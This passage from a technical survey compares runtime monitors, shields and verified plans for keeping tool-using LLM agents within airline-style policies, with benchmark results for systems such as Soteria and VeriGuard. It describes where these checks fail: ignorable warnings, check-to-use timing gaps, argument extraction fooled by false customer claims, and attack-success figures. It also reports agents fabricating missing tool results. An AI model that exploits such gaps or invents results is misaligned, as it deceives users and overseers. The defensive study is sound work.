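| Stop | 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stop | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop | 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stop | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
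| Warn | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

Warning the agent was clearly better than stopping it. With warnings at θ = 0.9, the agent completed about as many tasks as it did with stopping at θ = 0.3, and had half as many unsafe runs. But every version of the monitor lowered the completion rate. The unmonitored agent's completion and unsafe-run rates add up to 100%, which suggests that "completed" means completed safely. If so, the monitor reduced the rate of safe completion, whereas Agent-C usually raised it.

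Dantas and colleagues consider runtime monitoring the most mature way to enforce norms, citing the 65% drop in unsafe behaviour with warnings. They add that its guarantees cover only single steps or short horizons. The warning mode offers no guarantee, since the agent can ignore a warning.

The probabilities are also uncertain. ProbGuard learned each chain from 30 runs, but it estimates that finding P to within 0.1 with 95% confidence takes 185 to 1,016 runs with simple counting. For the household agents, the stronger guarantee it aims for takes 530 to about 100,000 runs. Even with that many runs, the guarantee assumes that the chosen facts capture everything about the past that affects the future. The chain also doesn't update during use, so an operator who switches to a new model would need to record new runs.

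Speed is less of a problem. Because the chain is fixed, a program can compute P for every state beforehand, and the check then takes less than 50 milliseconds for up to 32 states.

### Duties that arise from a violation

Look-ahead can't make every confirmation succeed, so the operator also needs a rule for when one fails. A *contrary-to-duty obligation* is a duty that takes effect when the agent has violated another duty. *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) gives the example of an agent that ought to keep a medicine cabinet full and, if the cabinet isn't full, ought to place an order next. The airline's rule might be that if the agent fails to confirm a cancellation, it must open a ticket so that a human can confirm it.

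This rule doesn't change the result of a check that only separates compliant traces from violating ones. Neufeld and colleagues, in their paper on safe reinforcement learning, prove that adding such a duty to a norm leaves the set of fully compliant traces unchanged. The duty takes effect only when a trace violates the original norm, and the check already rejects any trace that does. After violating the norm, an agent that opens a ticket therefore gets the same verdict as one that abandons the customer.

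The obvious fix is to accept a trace if the agent makes up for each violation. N2 then becomes

G(cancel → F(confirm ∨ ticket)).

But now N2 has no effect, because the agent can open a ticket every time and never try to confirm. Neufeld and colleagues prove this too, under mild conditions, and illustrate it with an example from philosophy that has two norms, "do not kill" and "if you kill, kill gently". The weaker reading permits any killing as long as it is gentle. This reading is more reasonable where the second duty compensates for the violation, as with some legal penalties.

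They also show the problem in a small game where a merchant has to carry goods through a forest to a market. The merchant must stay out of dangerous areas, but if it enters one, it must negotiate with the bandits by handing over its goods. Every route to the market crosses a dangerous area, so under full compliance the merchant can never leave home. Under the weaker reading, its best route goes through both dangerous areas, including one it could have avoided. Neufeld and colleagues picked these routes by hand from those the formulas allowed, because the shielding tool they wanted to use wasn't ready.

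### The normative supervisor

A *normative supervisor* did produce the intended behaviour in the merchant game. Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues, in *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, built it for agents that learn by trial and error. The supervisor intervenes before each move:

1. It translates the current situation and the norms into *defeasible deontic logic*, a logic of obligations in which one rule can override another.
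2. A theorem prover works out what is obligatory and what is forbidden in this situation.
3. The supervisor removes the forbidden actions, and the agent picks its favourite from the rest.
4. If no compliant action is left, the supervisor scores each action by the number of norms it follows minus the number it breaks, and offers the agent those with the highest score.

Contrary-to-duty obligations take effect under this procedure because it works out the duties afresh in each situation. Once the merchant is in a dangerous area, the duty to negotiate applies, even though the merchant shouldn't be there. In a check based on the automaton, entering the area leads to the dead state, where all continuations count as equally bad.

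The score in step 4 is crude because it weights every norm equally. For an airline, sending a refund to the wrong account would count the same as leaving out a greeting.

Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues tested the supervisor on Pac-Man, with a norm against eating ghosts. Over 100 games, an agent trained to eat ghosts ate an average of 1.7 per game without the supervisor and none with it. Its average score fell from 1,504 to 1,212, partly because eating ghosts earns points, but its win rate rose from 87% to 92%.

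In a variant that protected only the blue ghost, the agent still ate one occasionally, because it could reach positions where every move broke the norm. The researchers found four such positions in the logs and added a norm that steered the agent away from them. The violations stopped, but the win rate fell from 94% to 87%. A shield would find such positions automatically by working backwards, as in the cancellation game. The supervisor checks only the next move, so by itself it can't prevent the agent from cancelling when the confirmation service is down.

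Two later versions build the norms into the agent's training, so that it can learn to act earlier to avoid violations. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022) uses the supervisor to decide when to punish the agent. *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2024) trains agents to minimize penalties for violating norms written in LTLf. Penalties handle contrary-to-duty obligations naturally. If a missing confirmation carries a penalty of 10 points and a missing ticket another 5, the agent does best to confirm, but if it can't, it still has a reason to open a ticket. As with other trained behaviour, compliance isn't guaranteed in each session.

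All these agents choose from a handful of moves in a game. For an agent that calls tools, an operator could get much of the same effect by combining the weaker version of N2, which requires either a confirmation or a ticket, with a precondition like N1. The precondition would forbid opening a ticket for a cancellation until an attempt to confirm it has failed, so the agent couldn't use the ticket as a shortcut. A verifier can test the fallback separately by starting from a state in which the confirmation has already failed. *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* checks such duties this way.

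This also changes the cancellation game. If the ticket system always works, the agent can win from D by trying to confirm and opening a ticket if that fails. The shield can then allow the cancellation at A without a test of the service.

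## When the world departs from the plan

In the cancellation game, the tools could fail only in ways the operator had listed beforehand. A session with a real customer can depart from the agent's expectations in at least four ways:

- **A fact changes after the check.** At 9:58 the flown-status check returns "no flight flown". The flight leaves at 10:00 with the passenger on board, and the agent cancels at 10:02.
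- **A tool fails**, or returns something its contract excludes. The cancellation times out, or it reports success but the booking is still active.
- **The customer changes the request.** After the cancellation, the customer wants a flight on Friday instead of a refund.
- **An observation is wrong.** The passenger flew yesterday, but the airline's records are out of date and the check still returns "no flight flown".

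| Departure | Decoding a whole plan | Verifying a finished plan | Monitoring each call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight leaves after the check | Finished before the flight left | Finished before the flight left | Blocks the cancellation only if the monitor reads the flight status again |
| Cancellation times out | Covered only if the plan language has a branch for it | Covered only if the contract allows for it | Can control the next call, but not undo this one |
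| Customer wants another flight | The agent needs a new plan | The agent needs a new plan and a new proof | Continues as before |
| Check wrongly comes back clear | Cancellation allowed | Cancellation allowed | Cancellation allowed, unless the monitor has another source |

A decoder that masks one call at a time can query the booking record while the model writes, so it behaves much like the monitor but works from slightly older information.

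### Guarantees relative to a model

A decoder and a plan verifier both rely on a description of the world. The decoder treats `check_or_stop` as a clear check because the plan language defines it that way, and the verifier takes each tool's behaviour from its contract. Let M be the set of traces this description allows for a given plan. The verifier proves that every trace in M satisfies the norm. The real session produces one trace, and the proof covers it only if it is in M. If the cancellation times out and no contract mentions timeouts, the real trace is outside M, so the proof does not cover it.

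An operator can enlarge M by adding possible results to the contracts. The plan then needs a branch for each result, such as one that looks up the reservation after a timeout. If the operator adds too many results, it may be that no plan passes, as with the confirmation service that could fail forever.

Robotics papers state this condition explicitly. *Constrained Decoding for Robotics Foundation Models* (2025), which describes the same masking method as SafeDec, calls its main result "specification satisfaction modulo dynamics", meaning relative to the dynamics model. Yang and colleagues likewise assume "perfect truth value functions and transition model" when they argue that the Safety Chip can detect any violation in advance. The Safety Chip is a runtime monitor, so even late checking depends on a model, though the model has to be right over a shorter time.

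### The gap between check and use

If the flight leaves between the check and the cancellation, the agent still complies with N1. The norm requires an earlier check with a clear result, and the trace contains one. The automaton stays in "checked" however much time passes, so all three methods accept the cancellation, even though the airline wrote the rule to prevent cancellations after departure.

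One remedy is to require the check immediately before the cancellation:

¬cancel ∧ G(X cancel → clear)

The first part forbids cancelling in the very first call. The second requires the call just before any cancellation to be a clear check. In the automaton, any other call now leads from "checked" back to "unchecked". A decoder and a plan verifier can both enforce this, because it still concerns only the order of calls. But it doesn't limit the time between the check and the cancellation, and the agent might spend several minutes of that time waiting for the customer's consent.

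The norm could instead refer to the booking, as G(cancel → unflown), where *unflown* is true if the passenger has not flown any of its flights when the call is made. No earlier result can establish this, so a plan checked in advance can't guarantee it. A monitor can query the record just before the cancellation runs.

Even then, another process can change the record after the monitor has read it and before the tool runs. Security researchers call this a *time-of-check to time-of-use* problem.

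Closing the gap requires combining the check and the action into one *atomic* operation, which no other process can interrupt. The airline could offer a tool that tests the flown status and cancels within a single database transaction. It could also use version numbers, so that if the lookup returns version 17 of the record, the agent's cancellation succeeds only if the version is still 17. If someone has changed the record since, the tool rejects the cancellation and the agent has to check again. Either way, the operation is atomic only with respect to the database, so if the plane has left but the database doesn't show it yet, the cancellation still goes through.

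Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, looked for such gaps in 66 tasks from banking, travel, messaging and office work. In 56 of them, the reference solution reads some data and later acts as if the data could not have changed. They tested three defences with GPT-4o:

- Rewriting the user's request to discourage such sequences reduced the number of vulnerable plans from 55 to 53.
- An automaton that watches for risky pairs of tools caught only 14% of the vulnerable plans. GPT-4o had picked the pairs from the tools' descriptions alone.
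- Fusing two tools into one, so that the model doesn't have to read the first result before the second call, cut the average gap from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds.

If changes arrive at random, a gap that is 24 times shorter makes a harmful change about 24 times less likely. An attacker who can choose the moment may still succeed unless the database locks the record. A fused tool for cancellations would also need the condition built in, because the model can no longer stop after a bad result.

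Lilienthal and Hong report that all three defences together reduced the share of vulnerable executions from 12% to 8%. The 12% may count only the cases their automaton found, since 14% of 55 plans is about eight, which is 12% of the 66 tasks. If so, the defences reduced the count from about eight tasks to five, and both figures omit most vulnerable executions.

The gap can also open within a single step. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) studies agents that operate a web browser, where the page can change after the agent chooses a button but before it clicks. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, found only two papers on the gap in language-model agents.

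### Failed tools and wrong observations

A tool can fail before or after it has changed anything. *UndoBench* (2026) uses this distinction to test how well agents recover. If the cancellation returns "reservation not found", nothing has changed and the automaton stays in "checked".

After a timeout, the reservation may or may not have been cancelled. If the monitor assumes that the cancellation failed, the session can end without a confirmation that N2 requires. If it assumes success, it may make the agent confirm a cancellation that never happened. The safe option is to track both possible states, "checked" and "confirmation owed", and allow the session to end only if both permit it. The agent can find out which state is correct by looking up the reservation. If the record shows "cancelled", the monitor drops "checked" and requires the confirmation.

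Automatic retries can cause further harm. According to *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026), a plugin for Google's agent framework retries a failed tool up to three times. Retrying a lookup is harmless, but if a refund went through just before the connection dropped, a retry could pay the customer twice. None of the three norms forbids that. The refund tool can prevent it if each retry reuses the original request number and the tool ignores requests it has already processed.

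Agents also sometimes invent the missing result. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) reports that this happens even when the error message is in the agent's context. A truncated result is worse because the agent sees no error. If a lookup returns only the second of two flights, the agent may conclude that the passenger hasn't flown. The paper proposes a monitor that relies on the tools' outputs rather than on the agent's reflections. For N1, such a monitor would set *clear* only from the real result of the flown-status check, so an invented result couldn't allow the cancellation.

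A contract check on each result can catch some truncated or contradictory outputs. The contract for the lookup could require that the number of flights returned match the number in the booking. If the cancellation tool reports success but the record is still active, the rest of a verified plan is no longer trustworthy. Soteria, by He and colleagues, stops the session in that case.

A contract check can't detect a result that is wrong but plausible, such as "no flight flown" from an outdated record. The only defence is to check another source, such as the boarding system, because querying the same outdated database again would return the same wrong result. If two independent sources are each wrong in 1% of cases, both are wrong in 0.01%.

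### Planning again with a confirmation owed

When the customer decides to fly on Friday, the agent has cancelled RES123 but hasn't yet sent the confirmation. It writes a new plan that searches for Friday flights, books one and ends. The verdict depends on where the verifier starts:

| Step of the new plan | State if the verifier starts afresh | State if it starts from the trace |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Unchecked | Confirmation owed |
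| Search for flights | Unchecked | Confirmation owed |
| Book a flight | Unchecked | Confirmation owed |
| End | Allowed | Not allowed |

The new plan passes when checked on its own because it contains no cancellation, but the session does contain one and would end without a confirmation.

The verifier therefore has to check the session as a whole. If w is the trace so far, the combined trace wp must satisfy the norm for every path p through the new plan. This is easy with an automaton, because the verifier only has to start in the state the automaton reaches after w. A verifier that uses a log of calls first has to load the calls already made into the log.

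He et al. generate a new plan after each customer message, and their published encoding begins verification with empty logs. If Soteria verifies later plans in the same way, the proof for a new plan doesn't cover a confirmation left over from an old one. Soteria would then detect the omission only when it checks the whole trace at the end of the task.

Starting afresh is harmless for N1. The verifier ignores the old flown-status check and requires a new one before any further cancellation. This takes one extra call and gives a more recent answer. So an agent can safely discard old permissions when it replans, but it must keep its obligations.

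The current state of the world usually doesn't include those obligations. *A Temporal Planning Approach for Intelligent Flood Response* (2026) tests replanning by blocking a road or raising the number of evacuees about halfway through a plan, then planning again from the state of the world at that moment. For the airline, that state would show that RES123 is cancelled, but not whether the customer has received a confirmation. The operator could add the fact "confirmation owed" to the planning problem and require the new plan to clear it.

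*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) keeps more of the history. It stores the current data, a log of operations with their inputs and outputs, and a graph of the dependencies between them. After a disruption, the system uses the graph to find which later steps it has to change. The log also records how to undo each operation. This follows the *saga* pattern from databases, where every step Tᵢ has a compensating step Cᵢ. If T₃ fails, the system runs C₂ and then C₁.

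To compensate for a cancellation, the agent would have to rebook the same seats, which is impossible if somebody else has bought them. Even if the rebooking succeeds, the cancellation remains in the trace, so N2 still requires a confirmation. The operator would probably want a different message in that case and would have to specify it in the norm.

Promises to customers need the same care. *ALAS* (2025), a planning system that favours local repairs, warns that replanning everything can invalidate completed work. In a transport problem, a full replan may mean withdrawing pickup times already promised to passengers.

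Language models can lose track of constraints even when they have all the information they need. *MACI* (2025) describes a test in which a family is preparing Thanksgiving dinner when one guest's flight is delayed by three hours. GPT-4o's new plan left the oven unattended, which the instructions forbade. DeepSeek moved dinner to 7 p.m., an hour past the deadline. Two examples from older models don't show how often current models make such mistakes. But the oven rule resembles N2, since putting the turkey in creates a duty that the new plan must respect.

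### Experiments with disturbances

Few experiments compare different kinds of check under the same disturbance. The closest is a simulation in *Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics* (Huang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) of a rover that repairs equipment and delivers cargo at an uncrewed lunar base. Two of its actions are irreversible. Removing a module from a powered unit ruins the connector, and the rover can't take back cargo after handing it over.

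The main system uses a language model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, to plan as it goes, and checks each action before running it. A reversible action may run unless one of its preconditions is known to be false. An irreversible action may run only after measurements have confirmed all its preconditions. Huang and colleagues compared this system with PLEXIL, which runs prewritten procedures, and EUROPA, which plans within a prewritten model of the domain. Neither uses a language model.

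| Missions | Language model with runtime check | PLEXIL | EUROPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 routine missions | 19 of 21 runs | 7 of 7 | 6 of 7 |
| 6 with an unforeseen complication | 17 of 18 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| 1 with a second fault during the repair | 3 of 3 | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 |
| 2 with wrong inventory records | 5 of 6 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |

PLEXIL and EUROPA stopped and requested a new procedure from Earth whenever a complication went beyond what their procedures covered. They handled the incorrect records because their procedures already included a search for the right serial number. After engineers diagnosed the six complications and revised the procedures, PLEXIL completed four of those missions and EUROPA completed all six. The revisions took 39 minutes for PLEXIL and almost four hours for EUROPA. A plan fixed in advance can therefore handle a disturbance that its designers foresaw. However,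 the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the check's timing, because only one of the three systems had a language model to diagnose new faults.

A second comparison used the same planner and varied only which preconditions the rover had to verify. For each rule, Huang and colleagues ran 21,000 simplified trials with accurate sensors, and 27 runs in the full simulation.

| Preconditions the rover must verify | Trials with a hazardous action | Full runs completed | Median time |
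|---|---|---|---|
| Those of every action | 0% | 25 of 27 | 1,098 s |
| Those of irreversible actions | 0% | 25 of 27 | 991 s |
| None, but it avoids actions with a precondition known to be false | 7% | 24 of 27 | 801 s |

Verifying only before irreversible actions was as safe as verifying before every action, and faster. For the airline, this suggests rechecking the live record before a cancellation or refund but not before a lookup. Most of the harm under the third rule came from missing information. Huang and colleagues traced 2,033 trials with a hazardous action. In 1,405 of them the rover had never checked the false precondition, and in 616 it had only an inconclusive reading. A false inventory record caused the hazardous action in the other 12.

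Preventing hazardous actions also helped the rover finish some tasks. In one delivery task, another container already occupied the destination. With checks before irreversible actions, the rover completed five of seven runs. Without them, it completed two of nine, because cargo handed over at the occupied stand ended up on the ground, where the rover couldn't pick it up.

How long a check took depended on when the planner added it. Reading a serial plate usually took 5.7 seconds, but the rover needed an empty gripper to do it. In one mission the rover had already picked up the cargo, so putting the cargo down, reading the plate and picking the cargo up again took about eight minutes. A plan that included the reading from the start would have avoided most of this delay.

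Huang and colleagues also tested the runtime check with wrong observations. It allowed no hazardous actions in 5,000 trials with up to 2% of readings wrong, two in 1,000 trials with 5% wrong, and four in 1,000 with 10% wrong. In the full simulation, 0.7% of readings were wrong. The errors in the trials were independent of each other, so these figures may be too optimistic for an airline with an outdated database.

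The safety proof assumes that nothing changes between the last reading of the equipment's state and the action that follows, and the experiment didn't test what happens when something does. The mission clock stopped while the language model was working, which took a median of 16 seconds per call. A real rover's surroundings or a real booking system would keep changing during that time.

Benchmarks for tool-using agents inject many of the same failures but measure different things. *ToolMisuseBench* (2026) replays timeouts, rate limits, changed data formats and misleading error messages, and measures how well agents recover within a fixed budget. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) compares recovery policies under matched failures. In robotics, *DiMuRe* (2026) introduces nine kinds of disturbance, such as tipping an object over,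 while the robot carries out a task. It also notes that a disturbance can have a real physical effect without making the task fail. A comparison of norm checks would have to allow for this too, since a flight that departs mid-session matters only if the agent was about to cancel it.

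## Combining a verified plan with a runtime monitor

A plan verified in advance can go out of date during a session, and a monitor that blocks a call leaves the agent without a plan. Soteria, a system by He and colleagues, combines advance verification with runtime monitoring. It proves as much as it can about a plan before any tool runs, checks each call when the agent proposes it, and after a block shows the agent which steps of the plan remain.

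### Building and proving the plan

Soteria's planner writes a directed graph. Each node is a stage of the procedure, and each edge has a *guard*, which is a condition on the results collected so far, and at most one tool call. Every path ends in an accepting state, where the task is complete, or a halting state, where the agent can't safely continue. The graph must not contain cycles, so a plan can't retry a step indefinitely.

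The planner composes plans from *sub-plans*, which are the verified procedures described earlier. To cancel RES123 and refund the customer, the planner writes a short parent plan that calls the cancellation sub-plan. If that sub-plan reaches its accepting state, the parent calls the refund sub-plan. Otherwise, it escalates the case. The cancellation sub-plan's contract guarantees that the sub-plan will cancel the reservation if the policy permits it and otherwise leave the reservation unchanged. With sub-plans, 48.5% of plans passed verification on the first attempt, compared with 23.3% without them.

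Soteria turns each plan into proof obligations for Dafny, an automated program verifier. These obligations cover the tool preconditions, progress, and norms over the log of calls described earlier, and also require every state to be reachable. If a proof fails, Soteria sends the planner a description of the failure, and the planner can retry up to eight times. If some norms are still unproved after that, Soteria uses the plan for which it proved the most and lists the unproved norms as warnings in the agent's prompt.

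Soteria also tracks which tool results contributed to each variable. An operator can then require the refund amount to come from a reservation lookup, which rules out an invented figure. But this checks only where the amount came from, so a refund calculated as ten times the retrieved fare would also pass. None of the airline formulas in the experiments uses this feature.

Verifying sub-plans separately seems to leave a gap. One airline formula requires an agent that has looked up a reservation to run a flown-status check before transferring the customer to a human. Suppose a sub-plan looks up a reservation and halts, and the parent plan then transfers the customer without the check. The sub-plan contains no transfer and the parent's own log contains no lookup, so both can pass verification although the session violates the norm. The monitor would catch the violation at the transfer.

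### A monitor without a solver

For each proposed call, Soteria's monitor evaluates only the norms that restrict that tool. It doesn't need a solver because all earlier calls have known arguments and results. To check N1, it searches the trace for a clear flown-status check on the same reservation. After an approved call runs, the monitor re-evaluates any norms that depend on the result.

This test considers only the trace so far, whereas Agent-C's solver query looks for a compliant continuation. Soteria therefore leaves pending obligations such as N2 until the end of the task, when it checks all norms against the complete trace. He et al. don't describe what Soteria does if this final check fails. Before execution, Dafny can reject a plan in which some path lacks the confirmation. If the plan includes the confirmation but the agent skips it, the final check can detect this only after the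 reservation is gone.

### Strict and guided execution

Soteria can use a verified plan in two ways:

| | Strict mode | Guided mode |
|---|---|---|
| Calls that may run | Only those the plan allows in its current state | Any call the monitor approves |
| Plan required | Fully verified | Partly verified is enough |
| Protection against violations | The proof and the tool contracts | The monitor |
| After a block | The agent receives a list of the calls allowed now | The agent receives the reason and the remaining plan |

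Suppose the agent is about to cancel RES123 and the customer also asks about RES456. Strict mode blocks the lookup of RES456 because the plan has no such step at that point, while guided mode allows it because no norm forbids it.

In guided mode, the agent's prompt contains the plan as a flowchart that shrinks as results arrive. If the booking turns out to be 26 hours old, Soteria removes the branch for bookings up to 24 hours old and leaves only the refusal. After a block, the agent can look for another branch in the flowchart. If there is none, it has to work out the next step itself, so Soteria doesn't guarantee a verified way to recover.

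He and colleagues recommend strict mode for high-stakes work, but strict mode has no monitor to check the complete trace afterwards. This is a risk because the proof for a new plan may miss an obligation left over from an old one.

If a tool runs but its result violates the contract, Soteria ends the session because the proof relied on that contract. If a tool fails to run, for example because of a network timeout, Soteria stays in the same state, passes the error to the agent and lets it try again. Retrying a refund could cause the double payment described earlier. The monitor adds a call to the trace only after the tool returns a result, so the trace might not include the first refund.

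### Results on three benchmarks

The evaluation covers 207 tasks: 50 airline and 114 retail tasks from τ²-Bench, and 43 from Toolathlon, a benchmark of long tasks involving files, documents and a command line. There are 98 formulas: 24 for airline, 33 for retail and 41 for Toolathlon.

He and colleagues compared guided mode with four baselines:

- an agent with the policy in its instructions and no guard
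- NeMo Guardrails, which has a language model judge each call
- AgentSpec, the rule-based monitor
- Agent Behavioral Contracts, a monitor that checks preconditions and invariants

Each baseline figure below comes from whichever of the four did best on that measure. "Completed" includes tasks with violations. Soteria's completion rate equals its safe success rate because it had no violations.

| Benchmark | Model | Completed: best baseline | Safe success: best baseline | Safe success: Soteria | Cost per task: no guard | Cost per task: Soteria |
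|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | GPT-5.4-mini | 60.0% | 50.0% | 60.0% | $0.031 | $0.125 |
| | Gemini 3 Flash | 56.0% | 36.0% | 62.0% | $0.020 | $0.134 |
| | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58.0% | 30.0% | 70.0% | $0.076 | $0.132 |
| | Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.0% | 56.0% | 88.0% | $0.318 | $0.796 |
| Retail | GPT-5.4-mini | 28.1% | 20.2% | 35.1% | $0.036 | $0.154 |
| | Gemini 3 Flash | 42.1% | 38.6% | 45.6% | $0.031 | $0.132 |
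| | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38.6% | 31.6% | 56.1% | $0.074 | $0.195 |
| | Claude Opus 4.6 | 53.5% | 46.5% | 90.4% | $0.370 | $0.640 |
| Toolathlon | GPT-5.4-mini | 11.6% | 2.3% | 11.6% | $0.045 | $0.033 |
| | Gemini 3 Flash | 16.3% | 2.3% | 16.3% | $0.212 | $0.037 |
| | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9% | 4.7% | 9.3% | $0.341 | $0.083 |
| | Claude Opus 4.6 | 30.2% | 11.6% | 18.6% | $0.972 | $0.431 |

Soteria had 100% conformance throughout, while the baselines ranged from 42% to 93%. Its average safe success rate was 1.7 times that of the best baselines.

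The largest gain, for Claude Opus 4.6 on retail tasks, came from completing more of the required database changes and had little to do with norms. Without a guard, the model made the required change in 57% of the tasks that needed one, and it transferred 23 tasks to a human. In one of them, it made 11 calls to look up the customer, the order and the products, then stopped without making the exchange. When a plan specified the call and its arguments, the model made the required change every time.

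On the customer-service tasks, Soteria cost 1.7 to 6.7 times as much as the unguarded agent because it writes a new plan after each customer message. On Toolathlon, where it needs only one plan per task, it cost less than the unguarded agent. Part of the saving may come from the agent doing less. With Gemini 3 Flash, for example, the agent wrote to files 62 times with Soteria and 281 times without a guard.

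Toolathlon is also where completion fell, from 16.3% with no guard to 9.3% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 30.2% to 18.6% for Claude Opus 4.6. Safe success still rose, but by only two tasks for Haiku and three for Opus. Some norms may have made tasks impossible, since one forbids deleting any spreadsheet, document or JSON file.

### What the conformance score measures

The monitor enforces the same formulas that determine the score. Of the 98 formulas, 96 restrict a call's arguments or require something to happen before it, so blocking every violating call guarantees a score of 100% on them. The other two, both for Toolathlon, require the agent to read a file back after writing or editing it. The monitor can't enforce these by blocking calls, so perfect conformance on them is evidence that the agents did read the files back. None of the airline or retail formulas is like N2.

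The formulas sometimes differ from the policy. The retail formula for returns accepts any payment method in the customer's profile, so it would allow the PayPal refund that Agent-C blocked in the test by Kamath and colleagues, and the session would still count as conformant. The airline formula for cancellations is too strict because it requires a call to the flown-status tool. An agent that correctly infers from each flight's status that the passenger hasn't flown still violates the formula, which makes the baselines look worse than they are.

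Completion is a fairer comparison because the benchmarks score it without the formulas. On the customer-service tasks, Soteria beat the best baseline in seven of the eight combinations of model and domain and tied in the other. On Toolathlon, it tied twice and lost twice.

### The contribution of each part

He and colleagues also added Soteria's components one at a time and ran the airline tasks with each version. The first row below comes from the main experiment.

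| Version | GPT-5.4-mini: safe success | GPT-5.4-mini: violations | Gemini 3 Flash: safe success | Gemini 3 Flash: violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No plan, no guard | 34% | 29 | 28% | 25 |
| Unverified plan | 44% | 13 | 32% | 27 |
| + Verification | 46% | 10 | 32% | 24 |
| + Sub-plans | 50% | 12 | 38% | 22 |
| + Monitor | 60% | 0 | 62% | 0 |

Verification removed only three violations for each model, probably because the agents departed from their verified plans, which guided mode allows. Failed proofs are a less likely cause, since 65 of 68 plans passed in full once the planner had sub-plans. The monitor then removed all the remaining violations and produced most of the gain in safe success.

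The table has no row for the monitor without a plan. That version might do almost as well as the full system, or it might fail more tasks because blocked agents get stuck, which is the problem a plan is meant to prevent. The AgentSpec results can't settle this. When He and colleagues translated their formulas into AgentSpec rules, conformance on the airline tasks was only 62% to 86%. Full enforcement of the formulas would have given 100%, so the translation must have lost something. Comparing Soteria with AgentSpec therefore mixes the benefit of a plan with the benefit of a more complete check.

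The evaluation also included no comparison with Agent-C or token masking. Agent-C would have been the most informative baseline because it enforces similar formulas with 100% conformance and without a plan.

The results come from single runs, except for GPT-5.4-mini on the airline tasks, which He and colleagues ran five times with three planning retries instead of eight. Soteria's safe success averaged 50.8% (95% confidence interval 46.3% to 55.3%), and AgentSpec's averaged 48.0% (45.5% to 50.5%). A t-test gives p ≈ 0.18, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Soteria was clearly better than NeMo Guardrails (37.6%) and no guard (35.2%).

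In the main experiment, Soteria led AgentSpec by 10 points on the same tasks. Either the extra retries help more than you would expect from the small effect of verification, or the 60% was partly due to chance.

### VeriGuard proves the monitor instead of the plan

Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *VeriGuard*, combine proof and monitoring differently. The object of the proof is the program that will check the agent's actions. Before deployment, VeriGuard goes through four steps:

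1. From a security request in ordinary language and a description of the agent, a language model writes a policy function in Python, along with preconditions and postconditions for it.
2. VeriGuard looks for ambiguities in the request and asks the user about them, or makes default assumptions if no user is available.
3. It generates tests and revises the function until they pass or it reaches a limit.
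4. Nagini, a verifier for Python, tries to prove that the function meets its conditions. If the proof fails, the error goes back to the language model for another revision.

During a session, a language model extracts the function's arguments from the agent's prompt, output and other context. The function then allows or denies the action.

This extraction is the weak point. For N3, Nagini could prove that the function denies every refund whose destination differs from the original payment method. But suppose a customer who paid by credit card claims to have paid by PayPal. If the language model takes "original payment method" from the customer's message, the function compares PayPal with PayPal and allows the refund. Agent-C avoids this by reading the value from the database.

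The main test used Agent Security Bench, in which attackers try to manipulate agents through prompts, tool results and stored memories. The table gives averages over four types of attack.

| Model | Attacks succeeding: no defence | Tasks completed: no defence | Tasks completed: language-model judge | Tasks completed: VeriGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 51.9% | 42.1% | 40.2% | 63.3% |
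| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.1% | 56.7% | 51.5% | 67.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 63.7% | 43.1% | 44.6% | 57.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49.9% | 89.0% | 68.3% | 85.1% |

VeriGuard and the judge, a language model that received the same information and assessed compliance directly, both stopped every attack, but agents completed more tasks with VeriGuard. Much of this difference probably comes from how VeriGuard responds to a violation. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, agents completed only 38.1% of tasks when VeriGuard just blocked the action, about as many as with the judge. Asking the agent for a new plan raised this to 62.1% but let 11.9% of attacks succeed. When VeriGuard both blocked the offending tool call and asked for a new plan, agents completed 63.3% of tasks and no attacks succeeded.

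When Miculicich and colleagues added VeriGuard's components one by one, the attack success rate reached zero before they added formal verification. Verification may still protect against cases the benchmark doesn't include, but the experiment doesn't measure this.

VeriGuard also classified every request correctly in a test of access to hospital records. In a test of rules for web agents, its accuracy was 95% to 97%, slightly below the 98.4% of AGrail, an earlier system that learns its checks over time.

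### How the survey grades the evidence

Dantas and colleagues rated nine main claims in this field using GRADE, a scale from medicine that runs from "high" to "very low". They gave "moderate" to the claims that no agent scored above 60% on a broad safety benchmark and that language models write syntactically correct temporal logic over 90% of the time. They gave the other seven "very low", which means the true figure is likely to differ substantially from the reported one. These seven include the claims that runtime enforcement achieves 100% conformance in closed domains and that blocking lowers safe success (the "verifier tax").

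The grades are arguably generous, because Dantas and colleagues started every claim at "high", whereas GRADE normally starts observational evidence at "low". They note that a stricter reader should lower each grade by one level.

None of the nine claims is about combining a plan with a monitor, and Soteria isn't among the 38 studies. The same criteria would lower the rating of the evidence for Soteria's improvement in safe success by one level because the tasks are simulated, and by another because the result comes from a single study. That would make the evidence "low", or "very low" if the limited number of repeated runs lowered it one more level.

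### A latency budget for twelve calls

Published timings are scarce. Of the six enforcement systems for which Dantas and colleagues tabulated overhead, only AgentSpec had a figure in milliseconds. The budget below therefore combines measurements from different systems with some assumptions:

- **Model.** The agent uses a model as fast as GPT-5.4-mini whose token scores are accessible. It makes 12 calls.
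- **Calls.** Each call takes 1 second, including the model's response. This was Soteria's median time per step with the monitor. Without the monitor the median was 2.5 seconds, which He and colleagues attribute to costly errors. But blocking bad calls should save steps rather than speed up a typical one, so the budget uses 1 second throughout.
- **Masking.** A call has 80 tokens, and each mask takes 0.1 milliseconds. Both figures are guesses. In the slow case, each call takes 2.2 times as long, which is how much masking slowed the robot planner SELP.
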